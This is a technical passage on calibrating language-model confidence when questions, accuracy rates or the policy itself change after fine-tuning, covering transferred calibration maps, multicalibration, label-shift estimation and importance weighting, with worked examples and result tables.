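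GPT-3 was tested on two new sets of questions. "Multi-answer" questions have several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, and GPT-3 found them much easier than the training tasks, with a median accuracy of 65% compared with 21%. "Multiply-divide" questions were somewhat harder than the training tasks. The table gives Brier score / calibration error, the latter being a version of ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of predictions.

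| Confidence signal | Multi-answer | Multiply-divide |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 / 0.164 | 0.155 / 0.190 |
| Probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 / 0.337 | 0.104 / 0.094 |
| Probability that the answer is "True", fine-tuned | 0.337 / 0.384 | 0.117 / 0.071 |
| Best constant from the training set | 0.341 / 0.311 | 0.153 / 0.085 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that stated confidence generalised reasonably well to both sets. The Multi-answer results support this, although the model was underconfident there because its answers were right more often than in training. The Multiply-divide results are weaker evidence, because stated confidence had more than twice the calibration error of a constant prediction and its Brier score was no better. The signal that did best on one new set did worst on the other, so a single transfer test would have been misleading.

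Kadavath and colleagues tested transfer between more distant tasks. They trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict, from the question alone, the probability that it would answer correctly, which they call P(IK), for "I know". They set the training targets by sampling 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and counting the correct ones. The predictions were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions. The table compares a predictor trained on TriviaQA alone with one also trained on arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, in which the model completes a story passage.

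| Test set | AUROC, TriviaQA only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K (new to both) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The arithmetic row shows that ranking can transfer when calibration does not. The TriviaQA predictor was better at separating questions the model could answer from those it could not on arithmetic than on trivia, yet its Brier score on arithmetic was over four times that of the predictor trained on arithmetic. A developer with some graded arithmetic answers could probably have corrected much of this error with a new calibration map. A new map would not have been enough for LAMBADA, where the predictor gave low probabilities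 to all the questions and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 for always reporting 50%.

Training on four tasks also helped on GSM8K, which neither predictor had seen. However, the first predictor was mostly underconfident there, while the second was overconfident.

### Maps fitted on one dataset and used on another

Lin and colleagues and Kadavath and colleagues trained the whole model to predict its own accuracy. A calibration map has far fewer parameters, so it might overfit less and transfer better. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested this on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the much harder GSMHard. Their confidence signal was the average probability of the tokens in the final answer. One of their maps was isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing function that best matches the graded answers.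 In the table, the ECE after transfer is the starting value plus the change they report.

| Model | Fitted on → used on | ECE with no map | ECE with transferred map | ECE with a map fitted on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.413 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.355 | 0.056 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K → GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.264 | 0.077 |
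| Qwen3 4B | GSMHard → GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.304 | 0.019 |

Ma and colleagues describe transfer as strongly asymmetric because maps from the easier set lowered ECE on the harder one, while maps from the harder set raised it on the easier one. But the remaining error is about the same in both directions, and close to the difference in accuracy between the two datasets, which is 47 points for Llama and 24 for Qwen. The likely reason is that most answers had a raw probability close to 1, so the map could barely distinguish between them and mostly output the accuracy of the dataset used to fit it. A map from the easier set lowers ECE on the harder one only because the uncorrected model was even more overconfident.

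Temperature scaling followed the same pattern for Llama. For Qwen, the temperature from GSMHard slightly lowered the ECE on GSM8K, by 0.011.

These results are for two models and one pair of datasets that differ mainly in difficulty. Results for maps carried between sets of factual questions are more encouraging. In *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026), maps carried between TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA lowered ECE by an average of 13.9 points compared with the raw scores. Maps fitted and tested on the same dataset lowered it more, and transfers to or from PopQA were the weakest. PopQA's questions are about obscure people and things, so a given raw score may indicate less knowledge there. The maps hardly changed the ranking of answers, raising AUROC by an average of 0.24 points.

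*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) adjusts the confidence that a model's wording conveys and tests transfers between MMLU, SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA. Every transfer reduced a generalised form of ECE on average. On SQuAD 2.0, calibration fitted on TruthfulQA reduced the error by 0.149, slightly more than calibration fitted on SQuAD itself (0.137), but calibration fitted on MMLU reduced it by only 0.066. SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA, which transferred well to each other, also had the highest uncorrected errors, so the transfer might be due more to similar overconfidence than to similar subject matter.

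A temperature can make calibration worse when the questions it is used on differ more from the data it was fitted on. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of change in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They fitted temperatures for four preference-trained models on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, and used them on multiple-choice questions. They compared this with their method, CALM, which fine-tunes the model while encouraging more evenly spread probabilities. The table gives ECE.

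| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM trained on Alpaca | Temperature from multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 |

The temperature fitted on Alpaca worsened calibration for two of the four models. The answer format changed along with the questions, so this is more than covariate shift. When fitted on matching questions, ordinary temperature scaling had the lowest ECE of any method tested for three of the four models.

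CALM did better than the Alpaca temperature for three models, but it reduced Mistral's accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%. Its training objective rewards more even probabilities regardless of how often the model is right. It works when the model is overconfident and training stops at about the right point, so using it assumes that both conditions hold for the new questions. Training on matching questions did not reliably help either. When Jin and colleagues trained CALM on multiple-choice questions, Mistral's ECE was 0.253, three times as high as after training on Alpaca.

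Jin and colleagues also ran a test in which only the questions changed. They trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, both with free-form answers, and measured confidence as the share of sampled answers with the same meaning. The average error over the four models was 0.085 with no correction and 0.067 with CALM, whose advantage came mostly from Vicuna and Mistral. Xiao and colleagues' calibration-aware fine-tuning had worked well within a domain, but here it raised the error to 0.111, even with the best setting for each model. Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less certain targets, raised it to 0.646. The comparison didn't include temperature scaling.

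Some methods that train confidence on mathematics also report gains on factual questions, among them *CALIBER* (2026) and the CoCal method of *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026).

Because transfers vary so much, the safest option is often to grade a few new answers. Ma and colleagues found that 50 graded answers from the right dataset were enough for isotonic regression to improve calibration substantially. These answers helped most on the hard dataset, where a small random sample was more likely to include confident mistakes.

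### Calibration on many groups at once

Importance weighting requires the developer to know what the new questions are like before fitting the map. Multicalibration, which requires calibration within every group on a list, tries to prepare for many possible mixtures in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness. For a predictor f and groups that may overlap, the condition is:

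P(correct | f(x) = v and x is in group g) = v, for every confidence v and every group g.

One common algorithm starts with any predictor and divides the graded answers into cells by group and confidence. For each cell, it multiplies the cell's share of the data by the squared gap between confidence and accuracy. It picks the cell where this product is largest, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats.

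For the model that reports 0.8 on every question of the mostly-geography exam, the product is 1/3 × 0.2² = 0.013 for law and 2/3 × 0.1² = 0.007 for geography. Law has the larger product, so the algorithm first changes the law confidence to 0.6, then the geography confidence to 0.9. Each step lowers the Brier score by that subject's product, from 0.16 to 0.147 and then to 0.14. The final predictor is calibrated for every mixture of the two subjects, as long as accuracy within each subject stays the same.

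This works because the weights for any such mixture are a combination of the groups. Let g(x) be 1 if x belongs to group g and 0 otherwise, and suppose that w(x) = Σ_g a_g · g(x) for some constants a_g. Then for any confidence v,

E_new[(z − f(x)) · 1{f(x) = v}] = Σ_g a_g · E_old[g(x) · (z − f(x)) · 1{f(x) = v}] = 0,

because multicalibration makes every term in the sum zero. For the mostly-law exam, a_g is 1/2 for geography and 2 for law, but the developer never has to compute these numbers.

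*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to connect multicalibration with estimates for unknown target populations. It showed that a multicalibrated predictor can perform comparably to propensity scoring, the standard method of reweighting by estimated probabilities. The result concerns averages, such as overall accuracy, for which it is enough that the errors average to zero within each group. *HappyMap* (2023) shows that the estimate is good when the true weights belong to the class of functions the developer chose in advance. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends the guarantees to a wider range of prediction problems.

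If no combination of groups matches w(x) exactly, the error in the estimated average can be as large as the average distance between w(x) and the closest combination. In the exam example, suppose half of the graded law questions are about contracts, with an accuracy of 80%, and half are about tax, with an accuracy of 40%. A predictor that is multicalibrated over geography and law gives 0.6 to both. If the new exam contains only tax questions, the predictor is 20 points overconfident, because no combination of "geography" and "law" can give tax questions more weight than contract questions.

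Adding a tax group would fix this, but every group needs enough graded answers. The approximate definition that researchers use in practice is also weaker for small groups, because it allows a squared calibration error of up to α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.001, confidence can be off by about 4.5 percentage points for a group that makes up half of the questions, and by about 32 points for one that makes up 1%.

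*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso et al., 2024) applied multicalibration to language models, using groups based on the prompt and response. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) added groups based on how the model reasoned. Another language model read each chain of thought and answered questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

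They found that topic groups can hide large errors. Among computer-security answers with a topic-calibrated confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% when the model had considered several plausible answers in its chain of thought, and 90.6% when it had not. If the model considered several answers in 80% of such cases on a new set of security questions, accuracy would fall to about 58% with no change in topic or confidence.

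The table gives Brier scores for Qwen3-8B on new questions from the same four benchmarks. In the row with no groups, the map replaces each raw score with the average accuracy of answers with similar scores.

| Groups used | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
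| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Grouping by reasoning helped more than grouping by topic on every benchmark except PopQA. It also improved calibration within topics compared with the map that used no groups, even though the algorithm had no topic labels. This suggests that signs of doubt in the reasoning indicate similar errors in many subjects. A map needs this kind of regularity to work on subjects absent from the graded set.

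Fedorova and colleagues also tested their predictors on benchmarks that they had not used for calibration. They report that the predictors with reasoning groups transferred well, but that each predictor still did best on the benchmark it was calibrated on. They say the approach's most significant limitation is that it needs graded data that represent the intended domain.

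## Calibration maps when the rate of correct answers changes

Reweighting and multicalibration both assume the policy is as accurate as before on each kind of question. Fine-tuning usually aims to raise that accuracy, so an earlier calibration map can be out of date even if people keep asking the same questions. A developer can still correct the map without grading new answers if label shift holds instead, meaning that correct answers become more or less common but the distribution of scores stays the same among correct answers and among wrong answers.

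### Correcting the odds

Most work on label shift concerns classes whose frequency changes, and medical diagnosis is the usual example. Suppose a researcher trains a classifier on equal numbers of people with and without a disease, then uses it in a population where 10% have it. The disease causes the same symptoms in the new population, but a person with those symptoms is less likely to have it. A language model that classifies messages as harmful or harmless has the same problem when harmful messages become rarer.

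The same mathematics applies when the label is "this answer is correct". Let s be the model's confidence score, π the old accuracy and π′ the new accuracy. Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score s is correct:

P(correct | s) / P(wrong | s) = [P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] · π / (1 − π).

Label shift leaves the factor in square brackets unchanged, so

new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

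In one experiment, reinforcement learning raised a model's accuracy on HotpotQA from 39.7% to 63.0%. The odds of a correct answer rose from 0.66 to 1.70, a factor of about 2.59. If label shift held, a score that corresponded to a 0.50 probability of being correct before training would correspond to 2.59/3.59, or about 0.72, afterward. Both 0.20 and 0.80 would also rise, to 0.39 and 0.91 respectively.

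With more than two classes, the rule multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This can change the most probable class. When the label is whether an answer is correct, the rule doesn't change the answers or the order of their scores, so AUROC stays the same.

Label shift changes the true class probabilities, so even a predictor that gave the true probability for every input in the old data is miscalibrated on the new data and needs correcting. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates this with two classes whose shares change from 50% each to 20% and 80%.

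The prior-odds rule adds a constant to the log-odds, about 0.95 in the HotpotQA case. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because it only divides the log-odds by the temperature. A confidence of 0.50 that an answer is correct therefore stays at 0.50 at any temperature.

### Estimating the new accuracy without grades

The rule requires the new accuracy. Grading 100 random answers would give it with a standard error of at most five percentage points. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, showed how to estimate it without any grades. Their method is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting models to incomplete data. For correctness it works as follows:

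1. Start with the old accuracy as the estimate of the new accuracy.
2. Use the prior-odds rule to adjust the confidence of every new answer to the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the adjusted confidences as the next estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always adjusting the original confidences, until the estimate stops changing.

In the earlier example, a model was right on 50% of graded questions, and a calibration map gave short answers a confidence of 0.8 and long ones 0.2. On the new questions, 62% of the answers are short. The successive estimates of the rate of correct answers are 57%, 62%, 65% and 66%, converging on 70%. Short answers then get a confidence of 0.90 and long ones 0.37.

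The first of these estimates, 57%, is the accuracy expected under covariate shift. EM then raises the estimate to 70% only because it assumes label shift.

Saerens and colleagues also give a likelihood-ratio test for whether the class frequencies have changed. They recommend adjusting the outputs only when the change is significant, since an unnecessary adjustment can slightly reduce accuracy. With 100 new answers in the example, the test statistic is 5.8, above the 5% threshold of 3.84. The test detects a change in the scores without identifying the cause.

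Saerens and colleagues trained small neural networks on equal numbers of examples from two classes, then tested them on data where the first class made up 20%. On three medical datasets, EM estimates of that share ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%. Adjusting the outputs raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes and from 68.0% to 75.7% for liver disorders, but only from 91.3% to 92.0% for breast cancer.

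The older alternative uses a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier predicts each class when each class is the true one. Lipton, Wang and Smola developed a version for modern classifiers in 2018, known as black-box shift estimation. For correctness, choose a threshold and let a be the fraction of correct old answers that score above it, b the fraction of wrong old answers that do, and m the fraction of all new answers that do. Under label shift,

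m = a·π′ + b·(1 − π′), so π′ = (m − b) / (a − b).

In the example, 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones were short, so π′ = (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70, the same as the EM estimate. The scores need not be calibrated, because the formula uses only how often they fall on each side of the threshold. They must, however, separate correct answers from wrong ones. If a were 0.55 and b were 0.45, a one-percentage-point error in m would cause a ten-point error in π′.

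Small samples can also give impossible results. If only 3 of 20 new answers were short, the estimated accuracy would be about −8%. In *Bayesian Quantification with Black-Box Estimators*, Ziegler and Czyż (2023) avoid this with a Bayesian model that returns a range of plausible class frequencies. When the scores carry no information about a class, the estimate for that class keeps its initial uncertainty. They also note that label shift has to hold only for the classifier's outputs, not for the full inputs. For language models, correct answers may therefore change in wording or subject as long as their scores keep the same distribution.

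### Why the estimate needs calibrated scores

EM uses the confidences as probabilities, so errors in them can distort its estimate. Suppose the map in the example had been overconfident in both directions, giving 0.95 to short answers and 0.05 to long ones. EM would then estimate the new accuracy at 63%, while the confusion matrix would still give 70%. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proves that EM converges to the true class frequencies if the classifier is calibrated and its confusion matrix is invertible. With many classes, the whole list of probabilities has to be calibrated, not only the highest one. Correctness has only two classes, so ordinary calibration is enough.

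*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) compared the two methods on image classifiers calibrated in different ways. One way was bias-corrected temperature scaling, which also adds a constant for each class. The table gives the median squared error in the estimated ratios of new to old class frequencies, multiplied by 1,000. CIFAR-10 contains everyday images, and the retinopathy images show eyes that diabetes may have damaged.

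| Calibration on old data | CIFAR-10, EM | CIFAR-10, confusion matrix | Retinopathy, EM | Retinopathy, confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.95 | 0.92 | 56.7 | 25.6 |
| Temperature | 6.93 | 0.91 | 52.7 | 21.7 |
| Temperature and class constants | 0.22 | 1.04 | 10.4 | 14.2 |

For large shifts and the largest samples, EM was usually the worst method without calibration and the best with class constants. On the retinopathy images, however, it was also the best without calibration when the share of healthy eyes fell to 50%.

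The class constants help because they remove systematic bias. Fitting them by log loss makes each class's average probability equal its frequency in the calibration data, which a temperature alone does not ensure. Bias distorts EM's estimate because EM divides by the old class frequencies. Suppose a biased map gives 0.95 to short answers and 0.5 to long ones, although their true accuracies are 80% and 20%. If nothing has changed and the developer enters the true old accuracy of 50%, EM will estimate the new accuracy as 100%.

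Alexandari and colleagues recommend entering the average confidence on the old data instead, which is 72.5% in this example. EM then correctly estimates no change, but the map remains biased. On the retinopathy images, with temperature scaling alone, entering the true old frequencies lowered the adapted classifier's accuracy by 64 to 92 percentage points. Entering the average predictions raised it by about two points.

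A developer needs calibrated scores to estimate the shift that has upset the calibration. This circularity is easy to escape with a fixed classifier, because the scores only have to be calibrated on the old, labeled data. Fine-tuning makes it an obstacle, because the graded answers came from the earlier policy, and calibrating on them does not show how the new policy scores its own right and wrong answers.

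### Later methods for unlabelled data

The methods above estimate class frequencies. Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2024), in *LaSCal*, use those estimates to measure calibration error on unlabelled data. They sort predictions into bins by confidence. For correctness, their estimate of the accuracy in a bin would be

(π′ / π) × (share of old answers that are correct and in the bin) / (share of new answers in the bin).

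For short answers in the example, this is (0.70/0.50) × (0.40/0.62) = 0.90, so the old confidence of 0.80 is ten points too low. LaSCal then chooses the temperature that minimizes the estimated error. The table shows the average calibration error, summed over classes and multiplied by 100, on new data in which every class was equally common.

| Test data | Temperature from old labels | EM with class constants | LaSCal |
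|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.88 | 4.39 | 4.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.54 | 26.43 | 5.87 |
| Amazon reviews | 6.10 | 3.05 | 3.38 |
| iWildCam (animal photographs) | 17.33 | 19.31 | 14.71 |

The large advantage on CIFAR-100 calls for some caution because LaSCal chose a much higher temperature there than related methods did. Popordanoska and colleagues noticed this and suspect the optimisation process. A very high temperature would give each of the 100 classes a probability close to 1%, which is well calibrated class by class when all the classes are equally common but gives little information about any particular image. On the Amazon reviews, where language models predicted star ratings, LaSCal was slightly worse than EM with class constants. LaSCal's error estimates needed about 4,000 examples to be accurate.

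*Calibration of Network Confidence for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* estimates the network's overall accuracy on the new data, then adjusts the network's average confidence to match. This method did better than importance-weighting methods on several image datasets, but confidence that matches overall accuracy on average can still be wrong at each confidence level.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (April 2026), Zhang, Batista and Kanhere proposed a method that avoids averaging probabilities. It accepts the classifier's most confident predictions as true labels and counts how many fall in each class. It then goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident, adjusts each prediction to the current class frequencies, and adds the most probable class to the count. On CIFAR-10, with class constants and 2,500 calibration examples, its squared error for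 moderate shifts was less than half that of EM (0.57 against 1.23, again multiplied by 1,000).

The new method still needs calibration. Without class constants, it did worse than a confusion-matrix method under large shifts on CIFAR-10. It also requires the most confident predictions to be nearly always right. In the example with short and long answers, it would count every short answer as correct and estimate the accuracy at 62% instead of 70%.

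Better estimates of the class frequencies did not reliably produce better classifiers either. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted the predictions to the estimated frequencies, accuracy rose slightly under the largest shifts, but the classifier correctly identified a considerably smaller share of each class on average. They conclude that current methods for adapting classifiers to new frequencies are not consistently effective.

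### What fine-tuning does to the assumption

All these methods assume that the score distributions for right and wrong answers each stay the same. Fine-tuning tends to change both, since it alters the probabilities used to compute the scores. Suppose reinforcement learning raises a model's accuracy from 40% to 60% and makes it more confident in all its answers. The share of correct answers with high scores rises from 70% to 95%, and the share of wrong answers with high scores rises from 20% to 80%.

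| Score | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Old map after prior-odds correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 64% | 0.84 |
| Low | 20% | 27% | 0.36 |

The correction multiplies the odds by 2.25, which raises the confidence of high-scoring answers from 0.70 to 0.84, although their accuracy has fallen to 64%. ECE would be 0.06 with the old map and 0.19 with the corrected one, even though the developer used the true new accuracy.

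To see when the correction goes wrong, let L(s) be the ratio P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong). Without the label-shift assumption, Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × (ratio of prior odds) × L_new(s) / L_old(s).

For high scores, L falls from 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 to 0.95/0.80 = 1.19, a factor of almost 3. Higher accuracy raises the odds by a factor of only 2.25, so overall the odds should go down. In the HotpotQA case, the correction would raise the odds when they should go down for any score whose L fell by a factor of more than 2.59.

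Estimating the accuracy without grades makes the problem worse. After training, 89% of all answers have high scores, so the confusion-matrix formula gives an accuracy of (0.89 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 138%. This impossible value is at least a sign that label shift doesn't hold, because under label shift the share of high scores must lie between 20% and 70%. EM would converge to an accuracy of 100% and assign every answer a confidence of 1, with no sign of the problem.

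A smaller change can go unnoticed. Suppose training leaves accuracy at 40% but raises the share of high scores to 85% among correct answers and 35% among wrong ones. High scores now make up 55% of the total, and both methods treat the increase in confidence as a 30-point gain in accuracy, to 70%. The corrected map then assigns 0.89 to high-scoring answers, although only 62% of them are right.

The evidence from real models also fits label shift poorly. A single temperature largely corrected the calibration of Kadavath and colleagues' RLHF policy, which suggests that training had stretched the scores and that high confidences needed to be lowered. If training had also improved accuracy, the prior-odds rule would raise them further. In Yaldiz and colleagues' RLVR experiments, the smallest model became more accurate on OpenBookQA while its average confidence hardly moved, so the scores alone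 would have given little sign of the improvement.

*Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* weakens the assumption by dividing each class into hidden subclasses and letting only their frequencies change. For example, wrong answers might consist of hesitant guesses and confident misconceptions. The method would help if training removed the guesses and left the misconceptions, but not if it made the model more confident in the misconceptions.

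A more direct check is to grade a random sample of the fine-tuned model's answers and compare the scores with those from before training, separately for right and wrong answers. If both distributions are similar, the developer can pool the old and new grades and change only the prior odds. If either has changed, adjusting the prior odds is not enough and the rest of the map has to change too. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) similarly notes that classifiers' probabilities are often miscalibrated even without label shift, so correcting for class frequencies alone is not enough.

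### Where label shift is a fair description

If someone selects the graded examples only by their labels, label shift holds exactly. For example, a developer might collect 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from one fixed model to have enough errors to study. Label shift holds here because the model is the same and the selection did not depend on the scores. If the model is right 90% of the time in use, a map fitted on the balanced set gives confidences that are far too low. The prior-odds rule corrects them by multiplying the odds by 9, which changes a confidence of 0.50 to 0.90.

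A fixed model can also come close to this when the mix of questions becomes easier or harder. Under label shift, average confidence changes less than accuracy, because the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. In the example with short and long answers, accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, but the average uncorrected confidence rises only to 57%. This matches the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues reported.

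The calibration maps that Ma and colleagues transferred between GSM8K and GSMHard mostly output the accuracy of the dataset used to fit them. Changing the prior odds would therefore remove much of the error after transfer if the developer knew the accuracy on the new dataset. But the scores barely separate right answers from wrong ones, so the developer can't estimate that accuracy from them, and someone would have to grade a sample of the new answers.

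Even with a fixed model, the assumption fails when the new questions are hard in a different way. On questions that invite common misconceptions, a model may score its wrong answers much higher than it scores ordinary mistakes. Lowering the prior odds would then reduce confidence in these answers, but not by enough.

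## Confidence estimators trained on one policy's answers and used on another's

Adjusting the prior odds fails after fine-tuning because the answers come from a new policy, a change called policy shift. Policy shift affects every confidence estimator, meaning any model trained on graded answers to predict whether an answer is correct. The developer's options for handling it depend on what the estimator takes as input.

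### Reweighting the old policy's answers

Let x be a question, y an answer, and z 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Some estimators read only the text, so x and y are their whole input. Whether a given answer to a given question is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it, so P(z | x, y) is the same for both policies. If the questions also stay the same, policy shift is a covariate shift over question–answer pairs, with the weight

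w(x, y) = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x).

This weight is easier to get than the weight for a new mix of questions, because the developer can compute both probabilities instead of training a classifier to estimate their ratio. It is also finite for every answer, unless the old policy's sampler excluded unlikely tokens.

In an earlier example, preference training raised the share of assured-sounding answers from 30% to 76%. Suppose the developer had graded 100 of the old policy's answers and found that 56 of the 70 plain ones and 15 of the 30 assured ones were right, an accuracy of 71%. The developer can calculate the new policy's accuracy without grading its answers by giving each plain answer a weight of 0.24/0.70 = 0.34 and each assured answer a weight of 0.76/0.30 = 2.53. The correct answers then have a total weight of about 57 out of 100, so the new policy's accuracy is 57%.

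An imperfect estimator gives similar confidence to answers it can't easily distinguish, and the fraction of those answers that are correct depends on which policy wrote them. This is why it needs importance weights when it is used on another policy's answers, although a perfect grader would not.

### Why the weight fails for long answers

The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so log w is a sum with one term per token. Suppose these terms are independent and normally distributed with variance v. Their mean must then be −v/2 under the old policy, because the weights have to average 1. For answers of T tokens,

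E[w²] = e^(Tv),

and n old answers have an effective sample size of about n · e^(−Tv).

When v = 0.05, the new policy assigns about two thirds of the tokens a probability between 0.78 and 1.22 times their old one, which is a modest change.

| Length of answer | E[w²] | What 100,000 old answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1.05 | 95,000 |
| 50 tokens | 12 | 8,200 |
| 100 tokens | 148 | 670 |
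| 200 tokens | 22,026 | 4.5 |

If answers are 200 tokens long, the developer would do better to grade five new ones. Answers that include reasoning can run to thousands of tokens. A sample of 3,000-token answers would keep half its value only if the probability of a typical token changed by no more than about 1.5%.

Real token ratios are neither independent nor normally distributed, and fine-tuning leaves the probabilities of many tokens almost unchanged, but the total variance still grows with every token whose probability does change. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proves that the variance of such weights grows exponentially with length in a simple setting, and that rescaling the weights to sum to one does not prevent it. Reinforcement learning has the same problem when it trains on answers from a slightly older version of the policy, and *VESPO* (2026) calls plain importance weighting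 impractical for this reason. The usual remedy is to clip or truncate the largest weights, which reduces variance but adds bias, as *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) applied the weight to RLHF reward models, whose input is also only text. To control the variance, they raised the weights to the power 0.001. With that power alone, a pair of answers that the new policy makes a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more, so the correction almost disappears.

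On a summarisation task, Ackermann and colleagues raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summary from 59.6% to 71.7%. Besides reweighting, they changed the policy from which the KL penalty measures distance, and that change alone, with the old reward model, raised the share to 67.5%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came without reweighting, though each of these figures comes from a single training run.

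The developer can avoid the long product by letting the estimator read only the question and the final answer. The weight is then the ratio of how often the two policies reach that answer by any reasoning, which the developer can estimate by sampling. But the estimator can no longer use the evidence in the reasoning, which Fedorova and colleagues found more useful than the topic on three of four benchmarks.

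### When the estimator's input changes meaning

Many estimators take the policy's internal activations or its stated confidence as input instead of the text. After fine-tuning, the same question and answer produce different activations, and a stated confidence of "80%" may correspond to a different accuracy. The probability of being correct given the estimator's input has changed, so the covariate shift assumption fails and reweighting the old inputs cannot repair the estimator. Using a fixed model to process the answers avoids this problem. BaseCal, for example, scores every answer with the base model.

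Studies disagree about how much a change in the model harms probes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that probes matched to a model still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 further steps. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on a base model to separate true statements from false ones, and they worked almost as well on its instruction-tuned version. For statements about cities, a probe trained on the base Mistral-7B classified 95.8% correctly in the tuned model, compared with 95.9% for a probe trained on the tuned model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also reports successful transfer, to models trained on another model's outputs.

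The position a probe reads may explain part of the difference. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined how models represent a text's authorship. Post-training barely changed this information at the text's own positions, but reorganised the representation at the position where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, authorship also became harder to decode there on at least one set of texts. Confidence estimators often read the last position, so post-training may affect them more than it affects probes that read a statement.

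The drift is partly reversible without grades. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* ran the old and new models on the same texts and fitted an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) between their activations, which restored the probes in all nine cases. If such a map is accurate, the old estimator again receives inputs like those it learned from, and only a covariate shift remains. However, all these studies measure how well a probe classifies, not whether its probabilities stay calibrated.

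### When the policy learns from the estimator

Reweighting also assumes that the new policy is independent of the graded answers. That assumption fails if the estimator helps to train the policy. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) named this feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*. Their example is a protein engineer who trains a model on measured proteins, then uses it to propose new proteins with high predicted fitness. Each protein's fitness stays the same, but the choice of proteins now depends on the data, including its noise.

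Suppose a language model can answer in ten styles, each right 60% of the time, and the developer has graded 25 answers in each style. By chance, the highest-scoring style will be right in about 75% of its graded answers. A confidence estimator trained on these grades will therefore give that style a confidence of about 0.75. A policy trained to maximise this confidence will adopt the style but still be right 60% of the time. Weighting the graded answers by π_new/π_old does not correct the error, because it puts most of the weight on the same 25 answers.

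Fannjiang and colleagues correct for the dependence with weights that vary with the data. For each graded example and each possible label of the new one, they work out which inputs the procedure would have proposed if the new example, with that label, had replaced the graded one in the training data. Their prediction sets then contain the true label with the specified probability, averaged over both the training data and the new example. This would take far too much computation for a language model. With 10,000 graded answers and two labels, each new answer would require probabilities from 20,000 policies, each trained on slightly different data.

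Later work tries to make such guarantees practical for trained policies. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from an earlier policy assumed to be safe. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction as the ten-style example: importance ratios account for the difference between two policies, but not for the new policy's dependence on the data.

### CoCal: learning from the whole of training

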